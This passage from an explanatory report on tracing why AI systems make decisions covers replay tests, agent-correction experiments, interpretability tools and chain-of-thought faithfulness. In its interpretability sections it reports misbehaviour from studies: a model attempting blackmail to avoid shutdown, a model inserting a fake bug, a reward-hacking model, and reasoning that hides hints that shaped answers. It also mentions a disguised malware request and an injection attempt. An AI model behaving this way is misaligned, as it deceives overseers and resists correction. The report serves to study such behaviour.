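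A recorded seed wouldn't completely settle this. Staff could repeat the original refusal exactly on a deterministic server, then remove the sentence and run the model again with the same seed. But the same random numbers would now apply to different token probabilities. Another sampling method with the same overall refusal rates might turn those numbers into a different decision, so the result for this customer would depend partly on a technical choice unrelated to refunds.

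An average effect of 0.72 gives the shop more than enough reason to rewrite the sentence, but a court deciding whether the sentence harmed this particular customer would have only a probability to rely on.

### Testing suspected causes in agents

The refund test repeats a single model call. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates a similar test for teams of agents that take dozens of steps. A model splits a failed run into trials, each with a plan and the steps that carried it out. For each trial, the model names a suspect step, explains what went wrong and writes a correction, which may be a new plan or a clearer instruction from the orchestrator to another agent. Software then restores the system's saved state from just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue.

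The researchers ran each correction three times and counted a suspected cause as validated if at least two runs succeeded. If fewer succeeded but the agents had carried out the correction in at least two runs, the researchers judged the cause by how far those runs progressed towards the solution. They counted it as partially validated if there was enough progress and refuted if there was too little. All other cases were inconclusive.

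The researchers tested Magentic-One on questions from AssistantBench and GAIA, and a different team of agents on maths problems. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded after a correction and, where the paper reports them, the verdicts on the suspected causes.

| Tasks | Trials corrected | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
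| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Maths problems | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Many inconclusive results came from agents that couldn't carry out the correction. In one case, the web-browsing agent was told to jump to the end of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, corrections solved three tasks that had been inconclusive. Changing messages therefore can't test causes that lie in what an agent is able to do.

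The main results don't include a success rate for reruns without any correction. This is a serious gap because the researchers chose runs that had failed, and some of these would probably succeed on a second attempt by luck. If an unchanged rerun succeeded one time in five, a useless correction would have about a 10 percent chance of being counted as validated, which requires success in at least two of three runs. The researchers also tried two methods that revise the answer at the end of a run, and neither fixed any of 26 failures. But those methods don't restart the run from the suspect step, so they don't show how often an unchanged rerun from that step would succeed.

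Ma and colleagues couldn't use the failed runs that other researchers had published, because logs of the agents' messages weren't enough to restart the systems. They had to produce new failures and save the state at every step. Their replays continued to the end of the task, unlike the short ones in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

Reviewers re-examined the labels for 29 GAIA failures in the Who&When dataset and found 14 doubtful, some for more than one reason. In nine cases, the agents had tried several plans, and each plan could have its own decisive mistake. In five, it was unclear which agent was at fault. For example, an orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

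These doubts affect the scores of models that read traces. GPT-5 picked the labelled step in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the doubtful ones. Some of its apparent errors on the doubtful cases may be reasonable disagreements with the label. The sample is small and the reviewers were arguing for their own method, but the original annotators were also unsure about some of their labels.

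### Causes that work together or overlap

Even a well-designed test can mislead if it changes only one thing. In the refund example, the ambiguous sentence may matter only because the order record contains a delivery code that looks like a promotion. Staff can check this by testing all four combinations of keeping or changing the sentence and the code. The results for this example are again invented.

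| Ambiguous sentence | Delivery code | Refusals in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 42 |
| Removed | Present | 6 |
| Present | Removed | 7 |
| Removed | Removed | 5 |

Removing the sentence lowers the refusal rate by 0.72, removing the code lowers it by 0.70, and removing both lowers it by only 0.74. The first two figures add up to 1.42, so they can't be shares of the total effect. Nearly all of each element's effect depends on the other being present.

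A tester who started with a clean prompt and added one element at a time would see refusals rise from 5 to 7 with the sentence or to 6 with the code, and would probably dismiss both. Starting from the recorded prompt reveals their effects, which is a good reason to keep that prompt.

Changing one thing at a time also misses overlapping causes, such as a policy and a rule check that would each have produced the refusal alone. In that case, κ is 0 for both the policy team and the team that wrote the rule. Hu and colleagues make a party's responsibility proportional to κ, provided the party could have foreseen the harm, so neither team would bear any responsibility, and all of it would pass to the institutions that should have closed the gap. This seems wrong, because each team's mistake was enough to cause the refusal. Hu and colleagues include a condition to stop contributors from escaping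 responsibility, but it applies only when κ is above 0.

DoVer's verdict of "refuted" has the same weakness, because the method rejects a real cause if a second mistake still ruins the run.

Staff can find overlapping causes by changing two elements at once, but the number of tests grows quickly. Ten suspected elements form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. At 50 runs each, testing every pair takes 2,250 runs, and testing every combination takes 51,200. The trace can narrow the list of suspected elements, for example by showing that the rule check would have refused the order whatever the model decided.

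### Changes that create an unrealistic situation

A change can also affect the outcome for a reason other than the one being tested. If staff delete the whole policy to test one sentence in it, the model may refuse because it has no policy to apply. Deleting only the sentence is better, but a later sentence that begins "In such cases" may then refer to something else. Staff could also remove an unrelated sentence, such as one about opening hours, as a comparison. If that lowers the refusals from 42 to 20, the model is sensitive to almost any edit, and the result for the ambiguous sentence is weaker evidence that its wording caused the refusals.

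Replacing the sentence with wording the shop might publish is often more informative than deleting it. Using "Orders with a free-delivery code have the full 30 days" tests the suspected cause and a possible repair together. Any improvement might come from the clearer new wording as well as from removing the old, so staff who want to separate the two effects still need to test the version with the sentence deleted.

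Correcting an agent with a new instruction raises a similar problem. The instruction may give the agent information it couldn't have had at the original step. If the run then succeeds, it shows one way to complete the task, but that step may not have been a mistake.

The choice of replacement matters most when measuring the contribution of a whole party. Without its model provider, the shop has no assistant, so keeping the role filled, as required, means using another provider's model. The result depends on which one. If the replacement refuses in 30 of 50 runs, the original provider's contribution is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. If a more careful model refuses in only 2 of 50, the contribution is 0.84 − 0.04 = 0.80. More replays won't show which comparison is fair, because that depends on what the shop could reasonably expect from a provider.

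## What stays hidden inside a single model call?

Replaying the refund decision can show that an ambiguous sentence makes refusals more likely. But a replay only changes the text going into the model call and compares the text coming out, so it doesn't show how the network processed the sentence.

### What a trace records of a call

A complete trace of a model call contains the input tokens, the output tokens and the settings. Some providers also return the probability of each token in the reply and of a few alternatives. If the assistant's reply begins with its decision, and the trace gives "refuse" a probability of 0.84 and "approve" 0.16 at the temperature the shop uses, staff would know the refusal rate for this prompt without running it 50 times.

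That entry is less useful if the model writes reasoning before the decision. If the reasoning has already stated that the order is promotional, "refuse" may follow with a probability of 0.99. The uncertain choice came earlier, perhaps at the word "promotional", and staff have to search the probabilities of the whole reply to find it.

The trace doesn't contain the computation behind these probabilities. At each token, the network passes a vector, a list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while components called MLPs work on one token's vector at a time. The last layer's output determines the score of every possible next token.

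Suppose the trace has ruled out every step except the model call, which received the current policy and the correct date. The model's stated reason is "outside the refund period", which fits at least four different computations. The model may have treated the free-delivery code as a promotion with a shorter period. It may have miscounted the days between 1 and 26 June. It may have relied on a 14-day limit common in its training data instead of the policy in its prompt. Or it may have found the right period and number of days but failed to combine them.

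Researchers have found failures that resemble this last possibility. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how models combine several facts without writing out the steps. Models often compute an intermediate result in some layers and use it in later ones. Sometimes they compute it too late for the layers that need it. Llama 2 models reliably recalled the intermediate fact but often failed to apply it to the second step. Models also take shortcuts from the question to a familiar answer without computing the intermediate fact. In one set of tests, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when such shortcuts weren't available.

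Staff can test some of the four possibilities by editing the prompt. For example, if refusals stop when the prompt states that 25 days have passed, the model was probably miscounting. The shop may find a good fix this way without looking inside the network. But prompt tests only cover causes somebody has thought of, and they show which changes help without showing what went wrong in the computation.

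### Should anyone store the activations?

The obvious remedy is to log the activations along with the text. Take an illustrative model with 100 layers, whose vectors have 16,384 values of two bytes each. Storing one vector per layer takes

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,276,800 bytes

or about 3.3 MB per token. A long agent run with 100,000 tokens would need about 330 GB. The tokens themselves, at four bytes each, would need 0.4 MB.

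Most of these activations don't need to be stored. In an ordinary language model, the activations at each token depend only on the weights and the tokens up to that point. Anyone who has kept the weights, prompt and reply can recompute the activations by running the text through the network again, just as a lender can recalculate the subtotals of a scorecard.

This is easier than a replay because the recorded reply supplies every token, so none has to be sampled again. The recomputed numbers will still differ slightly from the originals because of rounding. If the trace includes token probabilities, the investigator should compare them with the recomputed ones. A large difference would suggest that the weights are the wrong version or that part of the prompt is missing.

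To allow recomputation, the trace must include the token numbers as well as the text, because software may split the same text into tokens in more than one way. It must also include any instructions the provider added, any reasoning text the provider withheld from the customer, and the exact version of the weights, since rounding them to save memory produces a different set.

If the shop runs an open model on its own computers, it can do all this itself or hand the files to an expert. If a provider hosts the model, the shop doesn't have the weights and may not have the complete sequence of tokens. The provider then has to do the analysis or let someone else do it on its systems, which is possible only if it kept that version of the model. The provider also has an interest in the result, since a fault inside its model could affect its other customers.

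A log of activations wouldn't solve this problem, because the shop couldn't interpret 16,384 unlabelled numbers without tools derived from the weights. Anyone who can make such tools can usually recompute the activations too. Logging makes more sense if the provider is about to delete the weights. The provider could keep the activations for a few disputed decisions, at 3.3 MB per token, and the tools needed to read them.

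So the main difficulty in an ordinary model call is interpretation. The investigator can have every number in the computation and still not know why the model refused, whereas in an earlier example the policy index was lost and there was nothing to examine.

### Scoring the input

Older explanation methods score parts of the input instead of interpreting the activations. LIME, from 2016, makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, from 2017, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Either could score the words in the refund prompt and might give "promotional" a high score.

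These scores have known failures. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but not on the artificial records these methods generate for testing, so the explanations could point to a harmless feature instead of race. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some highlighted much the same parts after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers, so the highlighting could hardly reflect what the network had learned.

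Even an accurate score would only confirm that the sentence matters, which the replays of the refund already showed. It wouldn't show whether the network classed the order as promotional or became generally more cautious because the input mentioned exceptions.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a prompt and a particular token of the reply. A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using different units, called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, they trained a network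 with 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

An attribution graph shows how the active features affected each other on one prompt. The strength of the arrow from a source s to a target t is

A = a × w

where a is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3 to the feature "say Austin". If a "capital" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2, and Texas has supplied 60 percent of the input.

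Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To test this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so two mechanisms contributed to the same answer. Causes can therefore overlap within a single call as well as between the steps of a pipeline.

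The same paper traces a real mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper. The researchers wanted to know why it hadn't done the same for Karpathy.

The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when the model acts as an assistant. Features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress them. Karpathy's name activated some of these familiarity features, even though the model apparently lacked information about which papers he had written. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated the same features for Batson, it made up an answer.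 A trace of the prompt and reply can't provide this kind of explanation. The finding also suggests a specific way to fix the problem, by training the model to separate recognising a name from having facts about the person.

The explanation is incomplete, however. In related experiments, the researchers often had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get an effect, which suggests that other parts of the network were also involved. The graph of the wrong answer alone wouldn't have revealed the mechanism, because the "can't answer" features were inactive and graphs normally show only active features. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. An investigator of the refund would likewise need a similar prompt that the model handled correctly.

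### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the findings covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the published examples are successes. An investigator has to study the prompt that produced the disputed output and can't choose an easier one.

The imitation network only partly reproduces the original model. In tests on a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with features, and the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 percent of cases. These were fairly hard cases, because they excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with more than 80 percent confidence. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22 percent of the MLPs' output, by a standard measure of error.

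To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes". The total then matches the original model exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace where they came from. In one example, a request for malware used scrambled capital letters, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph didn't show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. Since attacks on AI systems often use unusual text, the method may work worst on some of the prompts that most need investigating.

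The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why the network selected it. In one example, a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, and the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced "B" to a feature that marks the correct answer but left out how the network determined which answer was correct. A graph of a refund decision could easily have the same gap, showing that the model used the sentence about promotional orders but not why it selected that sentence over the 30-day rule.

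A graph describes the imitation network, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. The researchers checked this by making the same change in both networks. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, scoring about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same direction of change, but the differences grew over the following layers. Experiments that change the original model's answer are therefore better evidence than the graphs themselves.

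Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method, used as a safety check, would quite probably miss the computation that mattered. An investigator can therefore take a well-tested graph as evidence for a cause, but can't rule out a cause just because it doesn't appear in the graph.

### Words the model doesn't write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to read activations. Its "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, translates a vector from the middle of the network into a list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later.

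To build the lens for one layer, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts through the model. They measured how a small change in that layer's vector would affect the vectors that leave the last layer at the same token and at later ones. Averaging the results gives a table of numbers, J. Multiplying a vector h from that layer by J estimates its typical effect on the last layer, and the model's own output step then converts the result into word scores:

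scores = W × norm(J × h)

W is the table the model normally uses to turn its last vector into word scores, and "norm" rescales the vector first. The averaging picks out what the vector generally makes the model more likely to write, rather than the word it is about to write in this context.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers swapped the parts of the vector that stand for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged, the model answered "6". They tried similar swaps on 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate fact. The answer changed as predicted in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

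The words in the lens never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, but they can affect the model's behaviour more than that figure suggests. In another experiment with 90 prompts, the researchers split the representation of each intermediate fact into the part the lens can read and the much larger remainder. Swapping only the readable part changed the answer in 61 percent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent, and this fell to 6 percent when they prevented the remainder from affecting the readable part later on. So for this kind of question, the answer depends mostly on the readable part.

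It does much less in other tasks. In the experiments below, the model read a passage in a language such as Spanish, or one with lines of a certain length. The researchers checked whether the language or the number of characters appeared in the lens, then replaced it with a different language or number.

| Task | Was the word or number in the lens? | Did the swap change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
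| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Detect a change of language | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | No | No |

When Spanish was swapped for French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez but kept writing the passage in fluent Spanish. An investigator therefore can't assume that the model used a word just because it appears in the lens. The last row shows that the model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe such processing as automatic and say they can't predict which tasks will work this way.

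### Using the lens on a disputed output

In the refund case, the provider could recompute the activations from the recorded tokens and read the lens just before the word "refuse". Finding "promotion" there would support the first of the four possible causes. If "fourteen" appeared, the model might have relied on a limit from its training data. The provider could then remove the suspected word from the vectors and see whether the model still refused. A clear change would be evidence about both the original computation and what would happen with a different prompt.

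The lens can only show words that are single tokens, so an idea such as "not eligible because of a delivery code" might appear as scattered fragments or not at all. It also doesn't show how the words fit together. A list containing "promotion", "thirty" and "refuse" could appear whether or not the network classed the order as promotional. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

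Someone who already suspects deception will also probably find a word that fits in a long transcript. Ten words at each of 25 layers make 250 entries per token, or a million over 4,000 tokens. Comparison with another model helps. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its own reward system. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in its lens, even on unrelated questions, but never in the lens of a comparable model without that training.

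Anthropic's audits of its models come closest to a real investigation. In one, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it treated them as an attack rather than overlooking them. In an audit before its release, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and inserted a false one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

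These readings are plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that removed the words in these two cases to see whether the behaviour changed. It does report one for a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model normally recognised the situation as artificial and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, though evidently not the main one.

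All these examples come from evaluations that Anthropic ran on its own models. They don't show how well the lens would work on a customer's complaint about a deployed system, where investigators may not know which of several faults occurred and can't pick the clearest transcript.

Outsiders can use these methods on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, free software for making attribution graphs and testing them by changing features. It needs the model and a set of features trained for it. J-lens readings for some open models are also available online. For a closed model, a provider could log the lens readings of every call. Storing 250 words per token at four bytes per word would take 1 KB per token, or 100 MB for 100,000 tokens. The log would be a useful backup if the weights might disappear, but investigators couldn't use it to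 answer questions that need a different tool or another experiment.

### Splitting a call into smaller ones

If nobody can reliably explain a large call, the shop could ask the model to do less in each one. One call could read the policy and return the refund period. Another could decide whether the order is promotional. Ordinary code would then count the days and make the decision. If the trace shows "refund period: 30" and "promotional: yes" for an order that wasn't promotional, staff know which call made the mistake, and they can change "yes" to "no" to see whether the customer gets her refund.

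There is some evidence that writing down intermediate results moves work out of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest words in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 solved maths problems. This hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

Splitting the task into several calls lets staff see where the error occurred but not why, because the call that classed the order as promotional is still opaque. More calls also mean more places for errors. If each of three calls is right 98 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 94 percent of the time. The call that classifies the order may also need a detail that an earlier call left out of its summary.

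The next step may also not have used the recorded intermediate result. Suppose a model makes the final decision, and its prompt contains both the extracted period and the full policy. The trace records "30 days", but the model may have applied the policy's sentence about promotions instead. Staff can test this by changing the extracted period to 14 days and leaving the policy unchanged. If the refusals don't change, the model wasn't relying on the extracted period. A safer design gives the last step only the extracted values.

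Research on *concept bottleneck models* shows that even this isn't always enough. These models first use an input to predict concepts that people have named, then use those concepts to predict an answer. To identify a bird, for example, the first stage might estimate its wing colour and beak shape, and the second would use only those estimates to choose a species. A person can inspect the estimates and correct them.

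Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the loss of accuracy varied. An ordinary network got about 18 percent of the birds wrong. A bottleneck model got 20 percent wrong when the researchers trained both stages together and 24 percent when they trained them separately. On a second task, rating arthritis in knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

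A concept's value can carry information beyond the concept itself. A model usually passes on a probability, such as 0.62 for "yellow wing", rather than a yes or no. During training, the first stage may learn to output 0.62 for one species and 0.67 for another, and the second stage may learn to use that difference to tell them apart. A person would read both as "probably yellow". Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found such leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* and reported that the natural ways of preventing it didn't fully work.

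If the refund assistant passes only a "yes" or "no" to ordinary code, it can't pass on much that staff would miss. If it also had a field for free-text comments, their wording could affect the next model call in ways that staff wouldn't notice when reading them.

### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people shouldn't use opaque models for important decisions if an interpretable one will do. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would give the same answer as the model in every case, and nobody would need the original model. The explanation will therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether hers is one of them.

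Rudin also disputes that opaque models are generally more accurate. She argues that simple models often do about as well on tables with meaningful columns, after careful work on the data. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately.

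The usual reply to Rudin's argument is that many tasks don't come as tables. No short list of rules is enough to interpret every email a customer might send, let alone fix a bug in an unfamiliar program. These tasks can't be automated without an opaque model. Rudin has worked on interpretable networks for images, so she doesn't restrict her argument to tables, but nobody has an interpretable model that matches large language models at general work with text.

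Rudin seems mostly right about the refund. The shop wrote the policy, so it can store the 30-day limit and the list of promotional codes as data. The decision then takes a few lines of code that anyone can check, and the model only has to read the customer's message and draft the reply. The shop would still need a trace to find wrong dates and outdated limits, but it would no longer have to explain why a neural network applied a simple rule incorrectly. The reply to Rudin is much stronger for a coding agent or an office assistant, whose users can ask for almost anything.

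### Reasoning in hidden states

Even ordinary models do some reasoning that doesn't appear in their text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The copied sentence was normal, but the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it wrote only 49, but the lens showed the intermediate values 21 and 42.

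The number of layers limits how many such steps a model can perform in sequence before it produces the next token. Pan and colleagues explain that a model with a fixed number of layers can't solve problems that need more and more sequential steps as the input grows. Writing out the steps avoids this limit because each written token becomes input for another pass through the layers.

Some researchers have let models take more reasoning steps without writing them out. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) fed the vector from the last layer back in as the next input, so the model could take several steps before producing a word. A small model using this method solved 34 percent of school maths problems, compared with 43 percent using written reasoning. The method did better than written reasoning on a logic task that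 required searching through many possible paths, scoring 97 percent against 78 percent. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a model that runs the same group of layers repeatedly before each token.

A text-only trace loses more with such designs. The steps between the refund request and the answer might produce no text, so investigators would have no word probabilities to search for the doubtful choice and no written step to edit in a replay.

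Recomputation is also less reliable when vectors replace tokens. In an ordinary model, the recomputation can use the recorded tokens as input, so it follows the original sequence. When the model feeds its own vectors back, a small rounding difference in one step becomes part of the input to the next, and there are no recorded tokens to correct it. The design with repeated layers starts from random numbers, so the trace would also need to include them and how many times the layers were repeated.

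There is a good case for storing some activations here. If the illustrative model fed back one vector per hidden step, each step would take 16,384 × 2 bytes, or about 33 KB. Even 100,000 steps would need only 3.3 GB, a hundredth of the space needed to store every layer. The investigator could then start from any recorded vector, or change one and see whether the answer changed. But the vectors would have no accompanying text to suggest what they represented, so finding the step where the policy went wrong would depend entirely on tools such as the J-lens.

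## Does the model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Leading reasoning models still write out at least some of their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, looks like the missing intermediate state inside a model call. If the refund assistant used such a model, its trace might contain: "Bought 1 June, today 26 June, so 25 days. Policy allows 30. Order used a free-delivery code, and promotional orders may have a shorter period. Refuse." An investigator who read this would probably think she had found the cause of the refusal.

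She has some reason to think so, because the words about the delivery code were part of the input when the model wrote "Refuse".

The model receives the whole prompt as well as its reasoning when it writes its answer, so it can use a sentence in the prompt that the reasoning never mentions. If it refuses, the decision to refuse may come before the first word of reasoning. The reasoning may also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models solved more problems when they had meaningless filler tokens such as "..." to compute on.

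### What would make it an explanation?

Barez and colleagues set conditions for a chain of thought to be *faithful*, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the answer. Their example is a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30 cm.

For written reasoning to explain an answer, each step has to be causally relevant. A step fails this test if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. The answer also has to depend on the reasoning. Suppose the prompt for a triangle problem contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model gives 32 cm as its total without mentioning that line. Its steps about the third side are still correct, but they aren't the reason it answered 32 cm. Finally, the reasoning has to include every important cause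 of the answer, though not every computation in the network.

Barez and colleagues also require the reasoning to be sound, which can conflict with their other conditions. If the model refused the refund because it counted 35 days instead of 25, a faithful record would include that error and so be unsound. They concede that a model can reason badly and that soundness isn't strictly required, but then call all their conditions jointly necessary. An investigator can leave soundness out, because she needs a faithful record even when the reasoning is bad.

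Mistakes in the text can also show that some of the computation happened outside it. In another version of the triangle problem, the model writes that the third side is 16 cm and then uses 13 cm when it adds up the perimeter. The 13 can't have come from the written steps. Careful readers can easily find this kind of failure because the text contradicts itself.

Many researchers rely on chains of thought without such checks. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject. They found that 21.7 percent made claims that depend on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

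### A correct chain that fails a test

If every written step is correct, careful reading isn't enough to tell whether the steps explain the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small networks to solve arithmetic problems by writing one intermediate step. For 2 × 9 − 19, a network should write 18 − 19 and then 96, because the numbers wrap round at 97 and −1 becomes 96.

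The network might produce this chain by subtracting 19 from the 18 it has just written, or by computing the result directly from the original sum without using the 18. A researcher can test which it does by changing the intermediate step to 50 − 19 and letting the network continue.

| Intermediate step | Result if the network uses the step | Result if the network ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 − 19, as the network wrote it | 96 | 96 |
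| 50 − 19, after the edit | 31 | 96 |

When the training examples were free of errors, the networks learned to use the intermediate step. Ignoring it would have fitted the examples equally well, but using it left only one operation to learn instead of two, which is simpler. When the researchers put random numbers into enough of the intermediate steps, the networks learned to ignore them. This was less common when the sum had three operations instead of two, which made it harder to solve in a single step. The experiment shows that a network can write a perfectly correct chain without using it, but not how often large models ignore what they write, because these networks had only three layers.

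Staff can run the same test on the refund by replacing the remark about promotional orders with "A free-delivery code is not a promotion" and letting the model continue from there 50 times. If it now approves the refund in most of those runs, the written step affects its decision.

If the model keeps refusing, the result is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a model that explained why the square root of 144 is 12. It still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", because it could reach the answer another way. The deleted step may have contributed to the original answer without being necessary for it, as with the overlapping causes in a pipeline. Editing may also produce text so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably.

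### The hint experiments

Most tests of faithfulness change the prompt, which is easier than changing the reasoning. Researchers add a hint, as Eftekharizadeh did with the expert's supposed verdict, and check whether the model mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team rearranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option even when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, an Anthropic team used hints as direct as "the answer is C" to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

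In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Young counted it as influenced by the hint. One of the hints only reordered the options, so its influence was hard to detect in the text. The other five produced 10,276 influenced answers.

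Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The reasoning did so in 70 percent of cases overall, ranging from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56 and 81 percent.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 percent, almost twice Anthropic's. The difference doesn't mean the model had improved, since Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the provider may have updated the model.

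The design also probably makes the models look somewhat less faithful than they are. Young ran each question once without the hint and once with each hint, at a temperature of 0. Replies can vary between runs even at that setting, so some answers may have changed by chance. In those cases, the study counted reasoning that didn't mention the hint as unfaithful, even though the hint hadn't caused the change.

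### The rate depends on the classifier

The share of texts found to acknowledge a hint depends on how they are classified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A program that searched for 38 word patterns, such as references to a professor's opinion, found an acknowledgement in 74 percent of cases. A second method started with the same search and had three language models vote on the remaining cases, which raised the rate to 83 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found an acknowledgement in 70 percent, the figure reported above.

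The table compares the two methods that used language models.

| Hint | Search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 69% | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 97% | 54% |
| Hidden tags give this as the answer | 60% | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 81% | 78% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88% | 79% |

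The search and vote differs most from Claude Sonnet 4 on the professor. A model might write "The professor suggests C, but let me work it out", then give a calculation that ends at C. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 can reject it because the text presents the calculation as the reason. In 883 cases, only the search and vote found an acknowledgement of the professor, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did.

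The method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first for faithfulness under the search and vote but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. Young didn't check either method against human judgements and doesn't claim that one of them is correct.

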